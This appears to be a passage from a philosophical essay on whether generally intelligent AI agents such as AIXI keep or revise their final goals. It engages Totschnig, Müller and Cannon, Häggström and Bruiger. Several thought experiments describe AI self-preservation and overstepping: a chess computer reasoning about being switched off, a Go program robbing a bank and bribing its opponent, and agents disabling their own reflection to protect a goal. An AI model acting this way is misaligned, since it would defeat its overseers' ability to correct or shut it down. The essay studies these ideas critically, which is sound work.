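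This is a serious problem for an agent that stores its goal as a description and interprets it with its own concepts. AIXI avoids it because its goal refers only to the numbers on its reward channel. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a computer scientist's commentary on Totschnig's paper, distinguishes a fixed measurable quantity from the more abstract goal people have in mind. Only the abstract goal needs interpretation, and for AIXI that goal exists only in the designer's mind.

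A utility function that scores programs is similar. Learning changes which programs AIXI considers probable, and its actions may change dramatically as a result, but the function gives each program and course of action the same score as before. Even if the designer didn't foresee those actions, AIXI isn't autonomous, because it is still following the utility function it was given.

Totschnig's second, more ambitious argument is that a general AI would understand what goals are, and would therefore know that a goal has authority only if some higher value or principle supports it. The AI would treat a goal without this support as irrelevant, and would adopt only goals that seemed valid according to values it recognised. In an earlier paper, Totschnig considered four theories of where values come from: the objective world, reason, evolution and the individual will. He argued that under each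 theory, we should expect a general AI to change its original goal once it found the source of value.

AIXI could understand this argument well enough to make predictions about it. Some of its programs might simulate philosophers, and it might predict exactly what they would say about paperclips. But it would use that knowledge only to increase its reward. Nothing in its equation connects the belief that a goal lacks justification with a decision to stop pursuing it. Totschnig's argument depends on that connection, which he includes in his concept of general intelligence.

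Another difficulty is that if a goal needs support from a higher value, that value may need support too. If the chain never ends, the agent never has a justified goal. If it ends with a value that needs no support, that value works much like a final goal, and the finality argument applies to it. Totschnig could reply that people revise their values a few at a time, judging each by the others, and that none of them is final. That seems possible, but an agent that works this way is different from one that ranks every plan by a single number.

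Totschnig attributes the fixed goals of existing machines to their limited understanding. A self-driving car learns only about road traffic, so it can't learn anything that would make it question its purpose. AIXI is a counterexample to the idea that broader understanding is enough for a machine to change its goal. It considers every computable environment and keeps learning, but its goal stays the same. Totschnig could deny that AIXI understands anything, but then his conclusion would depend on understanding being more than the ability to predict and plan.

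Segerdahl (2022), a bioethics researcher, suspects more generally that participants in the debate aim to project the right human self-image onto future AI, and he questions whether that aim makes sense. His worry is relevant here because Totschnig's general AI resembles a reflective person much more than it resembles AIXI.

### Stepping outside the task

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a related point about the word "intelligence". They examine an argument that AI threatens human survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

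The premise about control uses "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, the human kind at a much higher level, while the premise about goals uses it to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of achieving a given goal. Müller and Cannon use AIXI as an example of instrumental intelligence and agree with an earlier observation that AIXI cannot revise its reward function. They argue that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and change them, as people do.

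Müller and Cannon's main evidence is that intelligent people can step outside a task. An adult playing chess with a child may decide that enjoying the game matters more than winning, or may stop playing because something important has come up. To become dangerous, a chess computer would also have to step outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that could realise this wouldn't also consider whether winning is worth it.

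Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go program called AlphaGo+++. On the usual view, it could work out that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but it couldn't come to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this boundary arbitrary.

Häggström replies that the program could consider both thoughts but would accept only the first. Considering a claim is different from concluding that it is true. A more intelligent agent may be less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Similarly, if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false if killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins.

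He gives the same answer about whether a paperclip maximiser could reflect on its goal. It could compare making paperclips with preserving ecosystems, but it would need some standard for the comparison. Its goal would still be to maximise paperclips, so it would favour whichever option led to more of them. Outside special cases like the ultimatum, it would keep its goal.

Häggström recognises that this reasoning could fail if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and that would compel any agent who knew them to act on them. He doubts that all of this is true but doesn't rule it out. If it were all true, an agent couldn't have a stable goal of maximising paperclips, which his argument assumes is possible. He therefore admits that the argument has "a bit of circularity".

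AIXI is a counterexample to the idea that thinking about a wider situation must eventually lead an agent to question its goal. It can reason beyond a game it is playing, because the programs it uses to model its environment can include the player, the operator and the power supply. But it can't revise its goal of maximising total reward. This limit isn't arbitrary, because AIXI is defined so that learning changes its predictions but not the quantity it maximises.

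AIXI is a limited counterexample because it doesn't represent its own reasoning as part of the world, and an agent that fully understood itself might also question its goal. But the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model does predict the effects of changing itself, and it keeps its goal because of those predictions.

Müller and Cannon's distinction still matters. If general intelligence by definition includes reflecting on final goals, then AIXI isn't generally intelligent, however many tasks it can learn. That definition is coherent, but it doesn't reduce AIXI's ability to achieve goals, which is what Häggström thinks the argument about danger requires.

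Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to Armstrong. As an agent's goal changes, it follows a path through the space of possible goals. Under the orthogonality thesis, the path could end almost anywhere. If moral truth compels every intelligent agent, all paths end at one point. There could also be an intermediate number of end points, or a path might never settle. AIXI's goal never changes, so AIXI provides no evidence about where the goals of goal-changing agents end up.

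### Whether a general agent must be alive

A more radical objection is that a goal from outside can't belong to the agent. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) bases this objection on biology. Things matter to organisms because they maintain and reproduce themselves and depend on an environment that can kill them. A reward can train an animal because the animal already wants food or comfort. Bruiger argues that achieving a goal makes no difference to a machine with no needs.

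Bruiger suggests that an AI may have to arise through some form of selection to be both autonomous and generally capable. Such an AI would pursue its own interests and might not serve people. The ideal of a universal machine that accepts any goal but has none of its own "may prove to be a contradiction in terms". He therefore recommends building powerful tools that remain under human control.

This doesn't show that AIXI is incoherent. Its equation defines the action with the highest expected reward, whether or not the reward matters to AIXI the way food matters to an animal. Bruiger may be right that AIXI isn't an agent in the biological sense, but its mathematical properties don't depend on whether it is one.

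Bruiger's claim about generality concerns how real agents could come to exist. It is somewhat plausible because selection gave animals useful expectations about their surroundings before they had to learn from their own mistakes. AIXI has no such history and relies on its universal prior, which may be a poor guide in a dangerous world. But training data and human teachers might also provide useful expectations. Bruiger doesn't show that selection is the only possible source, and he says only that the idea "may turn out" to be true.

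Bruiger's idea of autonomy also differs from Totschnig's. Bruiger says life's final goal is to keep itself going. Selection produced that goal, so no organism chose it. An evolved agent could therefore have a goal that belongs to it in Bruiger's sense but be unable to choose its final goal.

### A fixed rule behind every change

Defenders of fixed goals can also reply that any agent that seems to change its final goal had a different final goal all along. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did so and changed its behaviour, its goal had always been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that", rather than simply to maximise paperclips.

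*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) contains a formal model that invites this description. The agent's next goal is

Gₜ₊₁ = f(Gₜ, Sₜ, Δₜ, Eₜ).

Here Gₜ is the current goal, Sₜ is the state of the environment as the agent perceives it, and Δₜ measures the gap between that state and the goal. Eₜ stands for constraints such as ethical rules and users' preferences. The goal can change in every cycle, but the rule f stays the same, so the agent's real commitment is arguably to f.

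The problem is that any behavior can be described as pursuing a fixed goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that, without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 if the latest action is the one the policy would choose and 0 otherwise. Even a person who changes careers at random can be described as maximizing a fixed utility function of this kind.

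This function explains nothing, because it compresses and predicts the agent's behaviour no better than the policy does. Anyone who knows the policy can write down the function, and anyone who has the function can recover the policy by checking which action scores 1 after each history. If the policy is computable and has finitely many actions, the shortest programs for the two therefore differ in length by at most a constant. If defenders of the finality argument rely on the function, they make their claim true by definition, so no behaviour could count against it.

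A more specific rule can be informative. Suppose an agent makes paperclips for 100 days and then starts preserving ecosystems. The rule "pursue whichever known goal protects the most species" predicts what the agent would do if it learned of a third goal, and observers could test that prediction. The rule "paperclips for 100 days, then ecosystems" only describes what the agent has already done.

Whether the agent would protect the rule f also matters. The paperclip agent with an even chance of changing its mind gives up 5 clips to disable its own reflection, because it values only clips. An agent whose final goal is to do whatever careful reflection recommends would give something up to keep reflecting. A third agent might change its goals according to f without planning to protect or disable it.

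The second agent has a fixed higher-order goal, and calling it loyal to that goal helps predict what it will do. The third agent's goals change according to f, but it doesn't pursue f. A person's brain likewise changes according to the laws of physics, but that doesn't make obeying those laws the person's final goal. The third agent is therefore a better example of an agent without a fixed final goal, though Totschnig could call it fully autonomous only if it could also judge its goals.

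AIXI could resemble the second agent if a designer managed to write a utility function that rewarded following the results of reflection. It can't be the third, because its equation evaluates the whole future with one function. The third agent is possible but fragile, because if it began to plan realistically for its current goal, it would usually have a reason to stop that goal from changing. It can keep revising its goals only if it doesn't plan against the revisions, can't prevent them, or comes to value revision itself.
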